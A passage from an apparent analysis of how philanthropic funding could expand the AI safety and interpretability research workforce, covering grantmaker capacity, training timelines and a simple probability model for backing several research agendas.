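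Some groups that need researchers won't take the money. METR told Transformer that it refuses donations from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with on major risk decisions. An interpretability group that judged whether Anthropic's models were safe would have a similar conflict of interest if it relied on Anthropic's staff for funding. Companies can manage such conflicts without refusing all outside money. Goodfire, which has Anthropic as an investor, is now assessing OpenAI's models from the inside, and OpenAI has set rules for disclosing conflicts and cooling-off periods.

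### What holds funders back

Many of Anthropic's employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. If they gave in May 2027, charities took six months to approve grants, and programmes took three more to choose trainees (both durations are guesses), the first trainees would start in February 2028. They would finish a project that May, 18 months after the stock listing. A quarter of them could supervise in February 2030 if they developed as fast as in the model.

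The six months might be optimistic, because few people decide on these grants. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimated in 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide were distributing hundreds of millions of dollars a year for AI safety. Jake Mendel, who works on technical grants at Coefficient Giving, wrote that when his team isn't doing something, it is often because "we don't have enough capacity to think about it much". Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

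These teams are growing. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving tripled its technical AI safety team over the same period. Mendel thinks even junior grantmakers can help, because the strategy is still underdeveloped. But judging whether an interpretability proposal is promising takes research taste, so the most qualified grantmakers are often people who could otherwise supervise newcomers.

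A funder can partly avoid this problem by making fewer, larger grants. For example, a foundation could fund another 100 places at MATS without having to assess 100 projects. But this would give MATS's choice of mentors even more influence over what the field studies, and MATS would still have to find staff and space. AI safety fellowships of all kinds may train more than 2,000 people in 2026, so a funder who only adds more first projects could also leave more people without a job afterwards.

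### What one year and three years could buy

Funders could do most of the slow preparation before an emergency. They could agree on grants, keep a list of qualified people who want to work in the field, and ask experienced researchers from other subjects to supervise one project a year. The table assumes that they have done this and that the money is available from the first day.

| | One year's notice | Three years' notice |
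|---|---|---|
| Project researchers | Probably 100 to 200 more | Probably several hundred more |
| Independent researchers | Very few beginners, perhaps a few dozen recruits from related fields | Perhaps 60 former beginners, plus recruits |
| Agenda-setters | None that a funder can count on | Possibly a few, but nobody could say who in advance |

The numbers are rough judgments based on the model and on how quickly fellows have become productive.

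A late surge of money could create equivalent project researchers even at one year's notice, because the people who joined earlier also reached this level in months. In the model, the field trains 120 in a year, and trained people who couldn't find jobs would add to that number. AI agents might also do so much of the work at this level that the field would need fewer people than it trained.

Late funding would produce far fewer independent researchers than early funding. Hardly any beginners would become independent within one year. Experienced researchers from nearby fields might, especially if they worked with one or two people who knew the methods well. With three years' notice, 60 beginners become independent researchers in the model, but half of them reach that level only at the end of the period. These researchers would be able to choose and check a project but, unlike someone who joined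 in 2020, wouldn't have seen several favourite methods fail.

A funder with a year's notice who wants better research agendas would do best to help the people who already set them. Soares guesses that good support might make a leading alignment researcher about twice as fast. He has found that adding a second leader usually doesn't speed up the first, because each new leader pursues a different direction.

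But different directions are valuable when nobody knows which one is right. Suppose that every agenda would eventually succeed, and that each takes between two and ten years, with every length in that range equally likely. If n people start now, the chance that at least one of them finishes within three years is

1 − (7/8)ⁿ

That is 33% with three people and 87% with 15. With only one year, it is zero no matter how many people start. A funder with three years' notice should therefore back many different agendas at once. It would have to find people who already had an agenda, because training them first would take most of that time.
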